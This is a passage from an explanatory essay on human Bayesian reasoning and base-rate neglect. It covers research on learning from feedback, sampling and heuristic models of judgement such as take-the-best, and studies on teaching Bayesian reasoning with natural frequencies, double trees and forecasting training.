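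A different task gave a similar result. Participants voted for either a sure $6 or a risky option that paid $10 or nothing, and they got the risky option only if a computer also voted for it. The computer did so only when the risky option would pay $10, so voting for it guaranteed at least $6. After 99 rounds, 57% of participants who knew the full rules and payoffs voted for the risky option, compared with 75% of those who lacked some of this information. When Esponda and colleagues described the options in a more complicated way, participants who knew the full details were less sure of their first answer, and 70% of them ended up voting for the risky option.

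The informed students did have one advantage. At the end of the main experiment, after both groups had seen a summary of the results, everyone received a new problem with a base rate of 95% and a test that was right 85% of the time. About 25% of the students who had known the original figures ignored the new base rate, compared with 47% of those who had not. Some of the informed students had evidently learned why their first answers were wrong, whereas the uninformed students had only learned which answers fitted the results. But the informed students' estimates still averaged 85% after a positive test and 41% after a negative one, while the correct answers were 99% and 77%.

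### Which kinds of experience help?

To use the base rate, people need to see the evidence and the outcome together. In their *Online Appendix for Mental Models and Learning*, Esponda and colleagues describe a 1982 experiment by Jay Christensen-Szalanski and Lee Roy Beach. Participants who saw both the evidence and the outcome in each case used the base rate. Other participants read how reliable the evidence was and then saw 100 cases that showed only how common the outcome was. They did not use the base rate, although they had experienced it directly.

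They also need enough cases, which are hard to get when a condition is rare. In 200 rounds, Esponda's students saw about 24 successful projects with a positive test. A doctor who screened 200 women at the rates given in the mammography problem would see about 21 positive results, and only one or two of those women would have cancer. About one doctor in five would see no cancers among the positive results, and could conclude from a perfect count that a positive mammogram is no sign of cancer.

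Feedback can also mislead people when their earlier decisions affect which outcomes they see. Suppose a doctor sends only the 20 most worrying of 103 women with positive mammograms for a biopsy, and 7 of those 20 have cancer. If she never hears about the rest, 35% of the positive results she can check will have been right, although the share among all 103 is 8%. In a 2018 experiment by Esponda and Vespa, most participants treated a selected sample as if it were representative and were still making poor choices after long experience. People who avoid an option altogether may never find out that they were wrong about it.

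Even plentiful, unselected results are of little use to someone who does not examine them. Esponda and colleagues cite a 2014 study of Indonesian seaweed farmers by Rema Hanna and others. The farmers kept planting pods (pieces of seaweed) of the wrong size because they had not looked at whether size mattered, although the evidence was in their own harvests.

Delayed feedback probably makes learning harder too. A doctor may wait weeks for a biopsy result, and by then she may have forgotten how likely she thought cancer was. The students in Gluck and Bower's and Esponda's experiments all saw the outcome immediately, so these experiments cannot show how much harder delay makes learning.

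## Can a mind that uses heuristics come close to Bayes' rule, or do better?

A mind that uses heuristics can come close to Bayes' rule by using a few remembered or imagined cases instead of doing the full calculation. When data are scarce, a heuristic can even predict better than a method that uses all the data. Neither side made these arguments in their 1996 exchange. If the first is right, many of the errors that Kahneman and Tversky found are by-products of roughly Bayesian thinking. The second gives Gigerenzer a mathematical reason to prefer a rule that ignores information.

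### Predicting a total from one figure

In *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition*, Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2006) asked 350 undergraduates to make predictions, such as how much a film would take in all if it had taken $10 million so far, or how old a 39-year-old man being assessed by an insurance company would be when he died. Students answered one question on each of five topics and were asked to use intuition rather than complicated calculations.

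The base rate in these problems is how common each possible total is, such as how many men die at 60, at 75 or at 90. The evidence is the figure so far. Griffiths and Tenenbaum assumed that we are equally likely to come across a man at any point in his life, so the probability of meeting him at one particular age is 1 divided by his life span. Bayes' rule then makes the probability of each total proportional to

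P(total) × (1 ÷ total)

for totals at least as large as the figure so far, and zero for smaller ones. As the best guess they took the median, which the true total is equally likely to exceed or fall short of.

The best guess follows a different pattern for each kind of base rate. Life spans form roughly a bell curve around 75, so 75 is a sensible guess for a man of 18, 39 or 51, while the guess for a man of 96 should be only a little above 96. Most films take modest sums and a few take enormous ones, and the best guess for a film's total is always about one and a half times what it has taken so far, or $60 million for a film that has taken $40 million. For a pharaoh's reign, the best guess is the length of the reign so far plus a fixed number of years.

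The students' median answers were indistinguishable from the Bayesian ones for life spans, film takings, film lengths, the lengths of poems and terms in the US House of Representatives. They were also close for the baking times of cakes, which follow no simple curve. The students guessed too high for the reigns of pharaohs. Another 35 students, asked how long a pharaoh typically reigned, gave a median answer of 30 years, which is far too long. Someone with that belief should add about 12 years to the reign so far, but the correct amount, based on the historical figures, is only 6 or 7. Predictions based on the mistaken belief closely matched the students' answers, so the students seem to have reasoned well from a wrong base rate.

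Griffiths and Tenenbaum concluded that their results contradict the claim that people's judgements are insensitive to base rates. The results do show that people can use base rates they have picked up from everyday life. But like the experiments with babies, these questions do not test what people got wrong in the cab problem, so someone could do well on the questions about films and life spans and still answer 80% about the cab.

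### Two memories each

Each student made only one prediction per topic, so it was the group's predictions that closely matched Bayes' rule. Mozer, Pashler and Homaei (2008) replied that the group could look Bayesian even if nobody in it was. In their model, each person remembers a few cases, discards any too small to be possible, and answers with the smallest one left. For example, someone who remembers deaths at 40, 80 and 84 will say that a man of 50 will live to 80. If no case is left, the person adds a fixed percentage to the figure in the question.

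This model fitted the students' median answers better than Bayes' rule did, with only two memories per person. Different people remember different cases, so the memories of a large group cover the real distribution even though no member knows it. Choosing the smallest case also favours low totals, much as the factor 1 ÷ total does in the Bayesian calculation.

Lewandowsky, Griffiths and Kalish (2009), in *The Wisdom of Individuals*, tested this by asking each of 35 people for 20 predictions about each of eight quantities. After the first, each prediction was based on a random number between zero and the person's previous answer. For example, someone who had just predicted that a man would die at 80 might next be asked about a man of 52.

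A person with two fixed memories would soon settle on a single answer. If they remember deaths at 70 and 89, then once they have answered 70, every later question is about a man of 70 or younger, and they will always answer 70. In simulations, 77% of such people had settled on a single answer after ten rounds for film takings, and at least 94% had for every other quantity. By contrast, in the last ten rounds on film takings, 34 of the 35 real participants tended to predict larger totals when the figure they were given was larger. For film lengths, 16 of them did not, but a Bayesian would hardly vary the answer there either.

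The mathematics of this procedure predicts that if people apply Bayes' rule and answer with a random draw from the posterior, their answers will come to follow the base rates in their heads. The participants' answers came to resemble the real distributions, though they were too spread out or too bunched for some quantities. A Bayesian model fitted the answers better than the two-memory model for four of the six quantities, and slightly worse for the other two, poems and life spans.

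This rules out the possibility that people rely on the same two memories for every question, but not that they retrieve a new small set each time. Lewandowsky and colleagues point out that someone with a large store of cases who retrieved only a few at a time, with a suitable preference for small ones, would have produced the same results as a full Bayesian.

### Judging by small samples

The psychologists Adam Sanborn and Nick Chater made this idea into a general theory in 2016. They proposed that the brain draws samples, by recalling or imagining cases, and judges from them instead of calculating with probabilities. Icard gives a philosophical version in *Subjective Probability as Sampling Propensity*, in which a person's probability for an event is roughly how often their intuitive model of the world would produce it.

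Sampling avoids the hardest part of Bayes' rule, dividing by the overall probability of the evidence, which needs a term for every hypothesis. The mammography problem has two hypotheses, but a doctor facing an unexplained fever may have hundreds. According to *The samplr package* (Castillo, Li and Sanborn, 2026), statisticians use methods that move from one hypothesis to the next and only need to know how much more probable one is than the other, so the overall probability of the evidence cancels out. *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* (2023) proposes that the brain may use a similar method.

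A sample still has to become a number. Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020), in *The Bayesian Sampler*, take the example of someone at a village fair who wonders about the chance of knocking down a coconut. The person remembers or imagines N throws and counts the successes, S. The obvious estimate is S ÷ N, but after a single imagined throw this would be either 0% or 100%. So the person hedges by adding a small number, β, to the successes and to the failures:

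estimate = (S + β) ÷ (N + 2β)

With β = 1, one success in one throw gives an estimate of two-thirds. This adjustment applies Bayes' rule. Setting β to 1 means that the person considers every possible chance of success equally likely before sampling.

Samples vary, but over many of them the average estimate is

mean estimate = [N ÷ (N + 2β)] × P + β ÷ (N + 2β)

where P is the probability in the person's own model of the world. If N is 8 and β is 1, the mean estimate is 0.8 × P + 0.1. An event with a probability of 5% gets an average estimate of 14%, and one with a probability of 95% gets 86%.

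Several known errors follow from this formula:

- People's estimates are too close to 50%. In Edwards's urn problem, a person who drew only two samples, with β = 1, would say 74% on average instead of 97%, which is within the range that Edwards reported.
- The parts add up to more than the whole. Suppose three causes of death have probabilities of 30%, 20% and 10%. With N = 8, the average estimates are 34%, 26% and 18%, a total of 78%, but the estimate for all three causes together is 58%.
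- People sometimes judge two things together as more probable than one of them. Checking whether Linda is both a bank teller and a feminist takes more work, so Zhu and colleagues assume that people draw fewer samples for it. If the probabilities are 5% for a bank teller and 4% for a feminist bank teller, eight samples give 14% for the first, and four samples give 19% for the second.

Some cases also come to mind more easily than others. Words ending in "-ing" are easier to think of than words with "n" as the second-to-last letter, which would explain why people estimated that there were more "-ing" words.

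Base-rate neglect does not follow from the formula. The correct answer to the cab problem is 41%, and hedging would move it towards 50%, not to 80%. In the mammography problem, hedging would raise the correct answer from 7.8% to about 16%, still far below what most of Eddy's physicians said. A sampling theory can account for those answers only if it explains why the sample itself contains too many Green cabs or women with cancer.

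One possible reason is that people do not draw their samples independently. When they list animals, for instance, they tend to name related ones in a row. If each idea leads to the next, a short search will stay close to where it began, which Castillo and colleagues connect with anchoring on a starting number. Chater, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Probabilistic Biases Meet the Bayesian Brain*, hope that sampling will provide one explanation for anchoring, representativeness and the effects of easily remembered cases. Sanborn, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Noise in Cognition*, find a related pattern in the random variation in people's judgements, where errors depend on much earlier errors.

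Hedging makes a person's estimates inconsistent with each other, but usually more accurate. Jacob Bernoulli, one of the founders of probability theory, calculated that it takes more than 25,000 samples to be practically certain of knowing a probability to within two percentage points. People who estimate their chance of hitting a coconut by imagining throws imagine far fewer than that. In *The Bias Bias in Behavioral Economics*, Gigerenzer (2018) similarly defends visual illusions as by-products of an intelligent brain that has to infer a three-dimensional world from a flat image.

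### Can a Bayesian model explain anything?

Matt Jones and Bradley Love (2011) and Jeffrey Bowers and Colin Davis (2012) objected that Bayesian models of the mind are too flexible. A researcher can choose the prior, the likelihoods and the rule for turning a posterior into an answer. With enough freedom in these choices, almost any behaviour will count as optimal. Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis (2013) also questioned whether the mind's inferences are close to optimal, and complained that researchers often choose their assumptions after seeing the data.

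This objection applies to some of the experiments described above more than others. For life spans and film takings, Griffiths and Tenenbaum took the base rates from public records and adjusted nothing to fit the answers. They measured beliefs about pharaohs separately, though only after the predictions had failed to match the answers. They had no reliable record of how long callers stay on hold, so they worked out that base rate from the students' answers. A good fit in that case is weak evidence that people are Bayesian.

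The prior in Zhu and colleagues' model is a clearer example. They use the same β for simple events and for combinations, and acknowledge that no consistent set of beliefs would justify this. A consistent prior exists and is hardly harder to use, but someone who used it would make no systematic errors of this kind. They chose the inconsistent prior because people do make these errors. They suggest that a single formula may be more practical when it is unclear whether a question is about one event or a combination. That is possible, but they did not test it.

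Griffiths, Chater and colleagues (2012) replied to Bowers and Davis that a match between people and a Bayesian model does not show that people compute the optimal solution. In their view, the model helps explain why natural selection might favour one mechanism over another. This reply fairly defends the claim that people reason as if they used Bayes' rule, but it gives up the stronger claim that they compute with it. It also leaves open which mechanism people use. Researchers can investigate that by testing sampling models against rivals.

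The closest rival comes from Fintan Costello and Paul Watts. They propose that people count remembered cases but sometimes misread one, taking a success for a failure or the reverse. If this happens with probability d, then

mean estimate = (1 − 2d) × P + d

With d = 0.1 this is 0.8 × P + 0.1, the same as hedging with N = 8 and β = 1. So we cannot tell from average estimates of single events whether people are sensibly allowing for a small sample or just miscounting.

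The two models differ about conditional probabilities, such as the chance of frost if it is icy. Zhu and colleagues asked 59 students about the weather in England and combined their estimates in ways that should equal zero under both probability theory and the miscounting model. For closely related events, the sampling model predicts that these combinations will depart from zero in a particular direction, and seven of eight did. The sampling model also best fit the average answers of 40 students, while the miscounting model best fit those of 18.

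In a second experiment, with 84 people and less closely related events, the answers of 52 people favoured the sampling model and those of 32 favoured the miscounting model. But when Zhu and colleagues compared the models on the full spread of each person's answers, the sampling model did better only if they assumed that people draw few samples. When they allowed larger samples, the models tied in the first experiment, and the miscounting model fitted more people in the second.

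Both models also predict that someone's estimates for an event and its opposite will add up to 100% on average. Zhu and colleagues say this generally holds, but Castillo and colleagues cite several experiments in which the total was higher. There is fairly good evidence that people judge from samples, but weaker evidence that they adjust them by Bayes' rule. *Clarifying the relationship between coherence and accuracy in probability judgments* (2022), which uses the same model, claims only that the model is sufficient to produce the observed results, not that it is necessary.

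### Take-the-best

Gigerenzer's group approached heuristics from the other direction, by asking how well a simple rule could do without trying to imitate Bayes' rule. Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein published their best-known example, take-the-best, in 1996. It grew out of the earlier work on confidence, in which people used clues to decide which of two cities was larger. It works as follows:

1. Rank the clues by validity. A clue's validity is the share of correct answers it gives among the pairs in which one city has the feature and the other does not.
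2. Look at the most valid clue, such as whether a city is the national capital.
3. If only one city has the feature, choose that city and stop.
4. Otherwise go to the next clue. If no clue separates the cities, guess.

Take-the-best never combines clues. If one city is a capital and the other has a university, a major football team and a large trade fair, a person using the rule chooses the capital without checking the other clues. Multiple regression, the standard statistical method, weights every clue and adds up the results.

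In 1999 Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein compared take-the-best with regression, using 20 sets of real data on subjects such as house prices and school drop-out rates. They fitted each method to half of a data set and then used it to predict the other half. On the half used for fitting, regression was right 77% of the time and take-the-best 75%. On the other half, regression was right 68% of the time and take-the-best 71%.

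### How a biased rule can win

Gigerenzer and Henry Brighton explained such results in 2009 with a standard formula from statistics. If someone makes forecasts from a limited sample, then on average

squared error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is how far a method's forecasts, averaged over many different samples, lie from the true average. Variance is how much the forecasts change from one sample to another. Noise here means the unpredictable variation in the outcome, which no method can remove. The scatter of people's judgements, sometimes also called noise, corresponds to variance in this formula.

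Suppose a new clinic will see 55 patients a day on average, with a standard deviation of 10. The manager does not know this, but she has figures for two days and knows that clinics in the region average 50. She could use her two days of figures to forecast tomorrow's number, or ignore them and forecast 50.

| Forecast | Bias² | Variance | Noise | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the two days | 0 | 50 | 100 | 150 |
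| Regional average | 25 | 0 | 100 | 125 |

The regional average is biased, since it is always five patients too low, but it does better than the clinic's own average after two days because two days of data are a poor guide. After four days the two methods are equally accurate. After ten, the clinic's own average is clearly better, with an expected error of 110.

Take-the-best has a similar advantage. Regression has to estimate how each clue relates to all the others, and in a small sample many of those estimates will be wrong. Take-the-best ignores these relations, so its choices change less from sample to sample. Gigerenzer and Brighton also compared it with more flexible machine-learning methods and found that it often predicted better, especially when samples were small.

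This is good evidence that ignoring information can improve predictions, but weaker evidence that people predict this way. In two experiments published in 2003, Ben Newell, Nicola Weston and David Shanks found that only a third of the participants followed all the steps of take-the-best, and that many gathered more information than it requires. Other critics have pointed out that the rule is simple to use only once someone has ranked the clues, which may take a lot of data and calculation. Ordinary regression is also a weak benchmark, because it starts with no expectations about the weights, which makes its estimates particularly prone to error when the sample is small.

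### Small worlds and large ones

Gigerenzer also prefers heuristics for the more basic reason that Bayes' rule cannot be used at all in many situations. He takes this argument from Leonard Savage, the statistician whose 1954 book did much to establish modern Bayesian decision theory. Gigerenzer reports that Savage considered the theory a norm only for "small worlds", where a person knows every possible state of the world and every consequence of each action. Savage thought it would be "ridiculous" to apply the theory where unforeseen events could happen.

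The mammography problem is a small world. The woman has cancer or she doesn't, the test is positive or negative, and the problem gives all the probabilities. A company launching a new kind of product has no complete list of what could happen. Under Bayes' rule, a possibility with a prior of zero stays at zero whatever the evidence, and one that nobody has thought of does not enter the calculation.

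Chess raises a different problem, because the rules are completely known but neither people nor computers can calculate the best move by working through every possible game. Sampling is only a partial answer to this second problem, since many approximations to Bayesian calculations are also too hard to compute, as Gigerenzer notes. Pothos and Pleskac (2022), in *Rethinking Rationality*, observe that if imperfect sampling explains people's errors, rationality in the classical sense may be beyond any finite thinker.

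Bayesians can answer the first problem by reserving some probability for "something else". This keeps them from being certain that their list of possibilities is complete, but it does not determine how probable the evidence would be if an unlisted possibility were true. Savage gave a more practical answer. He agreed that nobody could plan even a picnic by considering every possible state of the world, and said that people should deliberately restrict a problem until it is small enough for the theory to handle. On this view, Bayes' rule remains useful in large worlds, but only within a simplified model that may turn out to be wrong.

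Heuristics have this difficulty too. Take-the-best ranks its clues by how well they worked in the past, so an unforeseen change can make its predictions wrong. The 20 data sets had fixed lists of options and clues, and the items to predict came from the same source as the ones already seen, so the results do not show whether heuristics do well when the possibilities are unknown. They do show that heuristics can do well when data are scarce, a problem that Bayes' rule can also deal with.

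### Heuristics as extreme priors

The clinic manager can combine the figures from her two days with the regional average. Suppose she also knows that the averages of clinics in the region vary around 50 with a standard deviation of 5. If both kinds of variation follow a bell curve, then under Bayes' rule she should give a weight of one-third to her own figures and two-thirds to the regional average. The squared bias is then about 11 and the variance about 6. Adding the noise gives an expected error of 117, which is lower than for either of the simpler methods.

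Both methods are extreme cases of this one. If the manager believed that all clinics had exactly the same average, her prior would be infinitely strong and she would ignore her own figures. If she had no idea how much clinics varied, she would rely on her own figures alone.

Paula Parpart, Matt Jones and Bradley Love showed in 2018 that the same is true of well-known heuristics. They started with regression, added a prior that keeps the clues' weights small, and assumed that the person knows which way each clue points. As this prior becomes stronger, the data have less influence on the differences between the weights. In the limit all clues count equally, and the method becomes tallying, which counts the clues in favour of each option. A second kind of prior suppresses the relations between clues. At its limit the method assesses each clue separately, which leads to take-the-best.

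This gives a range of Bayesian methods with ordinary regression at one end and a heuristic at the other. In all of Parpart and colleagues' simulations, methods between the two ends made the best predictions. They concluded that heuristics succeed because their built-in assumptions roughly fit the environment, and that giving information less weight is better than ignoring it. This conclusion is consistent with Gigerenzer's claim that success depends on the match between a rule and its environment, but not with his claim that ignoring information is an advantage in itself.

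Their proof leaves out the effort of calculating and the difficulty of finding the right prior. The clinic manager can find the best weights only if she knows how much clinics differ. If she doesn't know this and guesses 50, her expected squared error is 8 points higher than the best possible. If she relies only on her two days of data, it is 33 points higher.

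## Can Bayesian reasoning be taught?

People can quickly learn to solve problems like the mammography one. After half an hour to two hours of teaching, most students can find the answer from the bare percentages, which hardly anyone can do without teaching. Much of the skill can fade within weeks, depending on the method they learned. On questions about real events, where nobody supplies the percentages, an hour of training makes people slightly more accurate.

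### Why many expected teaching to fail

Kahneman and Tversky called the errors they found cognitive illusions, and the comparison with visual illusions made teaching look hopeless. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, even to someone who has just measured them. The biologist Stephen Jay Gould had the same experience with the Linda problem. He knew the right answer but kept feeling that Linda couldn't be just a bank teller.

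The analogy with optical illusions is weaker evidence against teaching Bayesian reasoning than it seems. Someone who has measured the lines can give their true length, however they look. Similarly, a doctor who knows how to work out the chance of cancer after a positive mammogram, and remembers to do it, can arrive at 8% even if that figure feels wrong.

Still, the first attempts at teaching, in which researchers gave people problems and corrected their answers, achieved little. A corrected learner finds out that 80% was wrong, but not how to get 7.8%, and the next problem has different numbers. Esponda's students could make use of being told they were wrong because they had a growing record of results to consult, which a person with one written problem lacks.

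### Two hours at a computer

The psychologist Peter Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer tried another approach in *Teaching Bayesian Reasoning in Less Than Two Hours* (2001). They wrote a computer tutorial that taught students to turn percentages into natural frequencies. One of their problems was about sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Suppose 10% of patients have sepsis, 80% of those patients have certain symptoms, and 10% of the other patients have the same symptoms. How likely is it that a patient with the symptoms has sepsis? The method goes as follows:

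1. Imagine 100 patients.
2. Divide them by the base rate, which gives 10 with sepsis and 90 without.
3. Take 80% of the 10, which gives 8 patients with sepsis and symptoms.
4. Take 10% of the 90, which gives 9 patients with symptoms but no sepsis.
5. Add the 8 and the 9. Of the 17 patients with symptoms, 8 have sepsis, or 47%.

Some students marked these patients on a grid, and others wrote the numbers into a tree diagram. A third group learned to put the percentages into Bayes' rule, which here means dividing 0.1 × 0.8 by the sum of 0.1 × 0.8 and 0.9 × 0.1. The test problems always gave probabilities, so the students who had learned frequencies had to convert the numbers themselves.

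Before the course, the median student solved between 0% and 10% of the problems. Right after it, the median was about 60% in the formula group and between 75% and 90% in the frequency groups. Both methods also worked on new problems. Five weeks later, the formula group had fallen to 20%, while the frequency groups were still at about 90%, according to *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks* (Hoffrage, Krauss and colleagues, 2015).

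The last figures are shaky because so many students dropped out that only tiny groups took the final test, and those who came back may have been the most motivated. Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer therefore repeated the study without dropouts. Fenwick and colleagues report that students who had learned the formula kept a success rate of about 70% when they could earn a reward, and some said in interviews that they had reviewed the material to get it. So people can retain the formula if they have a reason to review it. Frequencies seem to need less review, which matters for anyone who meets such problems only occasionally.

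The comparison was also weak because the frequency groups had a grid or a tree to fill in, while the formula group had only an equation. Any advantage for the frequency groups might therefore have come from the diagrams rather than the frequencies. Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer examined this question in their second study, as did a German team later with several hundred students.

### Double trees and unit squares

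Steib, Büchter and colleagues (2025), in *How to teach Bayesian reasoning*, randomly assigned 515 students of law and medicine to one of four computer courses or to no course. The courses took 32 minutes on average and included a worked example and an exercise with feedback. One course taught natural frequencies without a diagram. Another taught the tree diagram that German pupils learn at school, which has probabilities on its branches. The other two combined frequencies with a less familiar diagram, either a double tree or a unit square.

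In one of the test problems, 3% of pregnant women carry a child with Down syndrome, and a screening test is positive for 75% of them and 5% of the others. A double tree starts with 10,000 women and splits them into 300 who carry a child with the condition and 9,700 who don't. It then splits both groups by test result, which gives 225 and 485 women with positive tests. An ordinary tree stops there, but a double tree has more branches below that bring the groups back together by test result, so the 225 and the 485 meet in a box of 710. The student divides 225 by 710 and finds that a woman with a positive test has a 32% chance of carrying a child with the condition.

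A unit square represents all the women. A vertical line cuts off a strip with 3% of the width, which represents the women who carry a child with Down syndrome. In each part, a horizontal line marks off the share who test positive. The area of each of the four resulting rectangles is proportional to the number of women in that group.

The students took a test before the course, another right after it and a third about eight weeks later. Every problem gave three percentages and no diagram, and an answer counted as correct only if it was within half a percentage point of the right answer. Payment depended on taking all three tests, and nobody dropped out. The table gives the estimated share of correct answers for a student with average school grades in mathematics, which was 15% before the courses.

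| Course | Right after | Eight weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Double tree with frequencies | 72% | 57% |
| School tree with probabilities | 58% | 38% |
| Frequencies without a diagram | 56% | 34% |
| Unit square with frequencies | 54% | 33% |
| No course | 26% | 25% |

The double tree clearly worked best. After eight weeks, students taught with it still had an advantage of 32 percentage points over those who had taken no course, compared with 8 to 13 points for the other three courses. The untrained students also improved, by about ten points, perhaps because they had practised and had seen two of the questions before.

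These results are less favorable to frequencies than Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer's. Students who learned frequencies without a diagram lost more than two-thirds of their advantage in eight weeks, and did no better at any stage than those who learned the school tree. The two studies don't strictly contradict each other, because Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer always taught frequencies with a grid or a tree. But Steib and colleagues had far more students, so their estimates of how much people forget are more reliable.

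The students' rough notes help explain the differences. Right after the course, 86% of the school-tree group drew a probability tree, and eight weeks later 78% still did. Their scores fell much further, so many must have remembered the diagram but not how to get the answer from it. In the double-tree group, 79% drew the diagram with frequencies at first and 50% did so later, which is close to the share of correct answers. A student who can redraw a double tree has nearly finished the problem, because the diagram includes a box for all the women with positive tests.

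The unit square's poor results surprised Steib and colleagues. In an earlier course taught on paper, it had raised scores from about 10% to between 80% and 90%. This time only 58% of the students drew one immediately after the course, and 22% eight weeks later. Unfamiliarity can't be the whole reason. When Eichler, Böcherer-Linder and Vogel (2020), in *Different Visualizations Cause Different Strategies When Dealing With Bayesian Situations*, asked 540 future primary-school teachers, 33% knew the unit square and 28% knew the double tree, although 98% knew ordinary trees, and a double tree is an ordinary tree with an extra half. Unit squares are also hard to draw when a condition is rare. If 0.5% of people have a disease, their strip in a square ten centimetres wide is half a millimetre across.

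Students with better mathematics grades usually gained more from the courses. With the double tree, though, weak and strong students had gained about equally on the test right after the course. This is encouraging, because natural frequencies on their own tend to help people who are already good with numbers. But Steib and colleagues did not find similarly equal gains eight weeks later.

### Is it the frequencies?

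Ruscio (2003), in *Comparing Bayes's Theorem to Frequency-Based Approaches to Teaching Bayesian Reasoning*, taught 113 students in class to solve a mammogram problem. One group learned Bayes' rule, and the other three learned to use a two-by-two table, a frequency grid or a frequency tree. Right after the lesson, all four groups did equally well on new problems. Four weeks later, the group that had learned the rule solved fewer problems than any other group and understood the reasoning less well.

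Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer also found that people forget the formula faster than the frequency methods, but unlike Ruscio, they found a difference between the methods from the start. Both studies have the same weakness, because people were given a layout to fill in with every frequency method but not with the formula.

In *How to train your Bayesian* (2015), Sirota, Kostovičová and Vallée-Tourangeau compared two kinds of training. Both taught people to see how the groups in a problem fit inside one another, but only one also taught them to convert the figures into frequencies. The two kinds improved people's reasoning by the same amount, both immediately and after one week.

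They measured the support for this conclusion with a Bayes factor, a likelihood ratio for comparing two hypotheses. It was 5, so the results were five times as probable if the trainings were equally good as if they were not. Someone who thought the two hypotheses equally likely beforehand should now be 83% confident that the conversion added nothing. This is moderate evidence, and a week may be too soon to tell, since Ruscio's groups were also equal at first and differed only after a month.

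The result favours the nested-sets account of why frequencies help. Steib and colleagues' results also support it, since the school tree, which contains no frequencies, worked as well as frequencies without a diagram. They did not test a double tree filled with probabilities, so nobody knows how much of the double tree's success came from the extra branches and how much from the whole numbers. This hardly matters for a teacher, because the combination works best. It matters more for the theory that the mind evolved to handle counts, which these courses do little to support.

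The results of other studies are hard to combine. Büchter, Eichler and colleagues (2022), in *How to Train Novices in Bayesian Reasoning*, surveyed eleven training studies before designing new courses for students of law and medicine. Steib and colleagues, from the same research group, describe the earlier results as mixed. Some researchers found that frequency diagrams had a large advantage over teaching with probabilities, and others found none. Only a few studies tested people again weeks later, and several had no untrained group, which makes a course look better than it is. Untrained students in Steib and colleagues' study gained about ten points, and a researcher who ignored them would have credited that gain to every course.

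### A recipe or a habit?

Someone who solves the sepsis problem after a course may have understood it or only learned where to put three numbers. Steib and colleagues have some evidence of understanding. Their courses explained only how to find the chance that a person with a positive test is ill, but students did about as well when asked for the chance that a person with a negative test is healthy. Law students also did as well on a medical problem as on legal ones, such as how far to trust a lie detector, and medical students did equally well on a legal problem.

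People can also extend the method to harder problems. Hoffrage and colleagues gave participants short written instructions for the simplest kind of problem, with two hypotheses and one test that is either positive or negative. Participants then correctly solved 81% of problems with two tests, and 40% of problems with one test that had three possible results. Someone who had only memorized where three numbers go could not have solved these harder problems.

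Another course, a short video by Starns, Cohen and colleagues, taught the bar-drawing method that one of Gigerenzer and Hoffrage's students had invented. According to the literature review *The Use of Visualizations to Improve Bayesian Reasoning*, people who watched it did better afterwards, and practice on the problems did not explain the improvement. *Instruction in information structuring improves Bayesian judgment in intelligence analysts* reports that teaching professional analysts to arrange the figures brought their judgements closer to Bayes' rule.

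In all of these tests, though, people knew what kind of problem they were facing. Each problem stated the base rate and the accuracy of the evidence, usually soon after a lesson on how to combine them. A juror listening to a witness has to notice that a base rate matters, decide which one is relevant and guess how reliable the witness is, so a student could master the double tree and still not think of using it in court.

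Büchter and colleagues' definition of Bayesian reasoning also includes being able to tell how the answer changes when one of the figures changes, and to explain the result to someone else. These two skills are closer to what a doctor or judge has to do than calculating to the nearest half a percentage point, but they still start from known figures.

In 1986, Geoffrey Fong, David Krantz and Richard Nisbett tested whether students would use statistical reasoning out of habit, without knowing they were being tested. They telephoned people taking a statistics course and pretended to be conducting a survey about sport. One question was why players who have an outstanding first season usually do worse in their second. Students called at the end of the course mentioned chance more often than those called at the beginning. They were evidently applying some of what they had learned outside the classroom,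 although the question was about luck in small samples and not about Bayes' rule.

### Forecasting world events

The largest test on untidy questions came from forecasting tournaments that an American intelligence research agency sponsored between 2011 and 2015. Volunteers estimated the probability of events such as Silvio Berlusconi leaving office before 1 January 2012. They were given no base rates and had to decide for themselves what counted as evidence. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports an experiment in which some volunteers were randomly assigned to a training module of about 45 minutes and others to no training.

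The module covered more than Bayes' rule. It taught people to look for a reference class of similar past cases and to start from how often the event had happened among them. It also taught them to average estimates from models, polls and experts, and to avoid overconfidence and base-rate neglect. In the first year, some volunteers took a different module, on imagining scenarios, which taught them to consider more possible futures, to avoid predicting too much change and to make sure their probabilities did not add up to more than 100%.

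Mellers and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score. For a question with two possible outcomes it is

score = 2 × (forecast − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 90% scores 0.02 if the event happens and 1.62 if it doesn't, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.5. The table gives average scores for people who worked alone, on questions that stayed open for at least a month.

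| | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1, no training | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Year 1, probability training | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| Year 2, no training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Year 2, probability training | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |

The trained forecasters did slightly better in every column. Waiting for more news improved the scores far more than training did. The second-year comparison probably understates the benefit of training, because some of the "untrained" forecasters had taken the scenario module the year before.

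Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, followed the experiment for four years and found that less than an hour of training improved people's scores by 6 to 11% compared with no training. The gain is modest but valuable for so little teaching, particularly since earlier researchers had found that only warning people about biases did little good. Taking part in an earlier year did not by itself improve scores significantly.

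The benefit lasted through tournaments of eight to ten months, much longer than the gaps in the classroom studies. But forecasters could reread the module at any time and saw their own scores. The experiment therefore measures what people can do with a reference text and feedback, and provides little evidence of how much they would remember without them.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from thinking more like a Bayesian. In the fourth year, Chang and colleagues asked trained forecasters who were explaining a forecast to tick the principles they had used. Those who said they had compared the case with similar ones tended to be more accurate, as one would expect if they had learned to use base rates. But the forecasters chose when to use this principle, and they may have used it on easier questions.

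Chang and colleagues found that the scenario module improved first-year scores by 11% and the probability module by 10%. Mellers and colleagues, who also included people who worked in teams, found the probability module somewhat better. If a lesson on imagining scenarios helps nearly as much as one on probability, some of the benefit may come simply from thinking carefully about a question.

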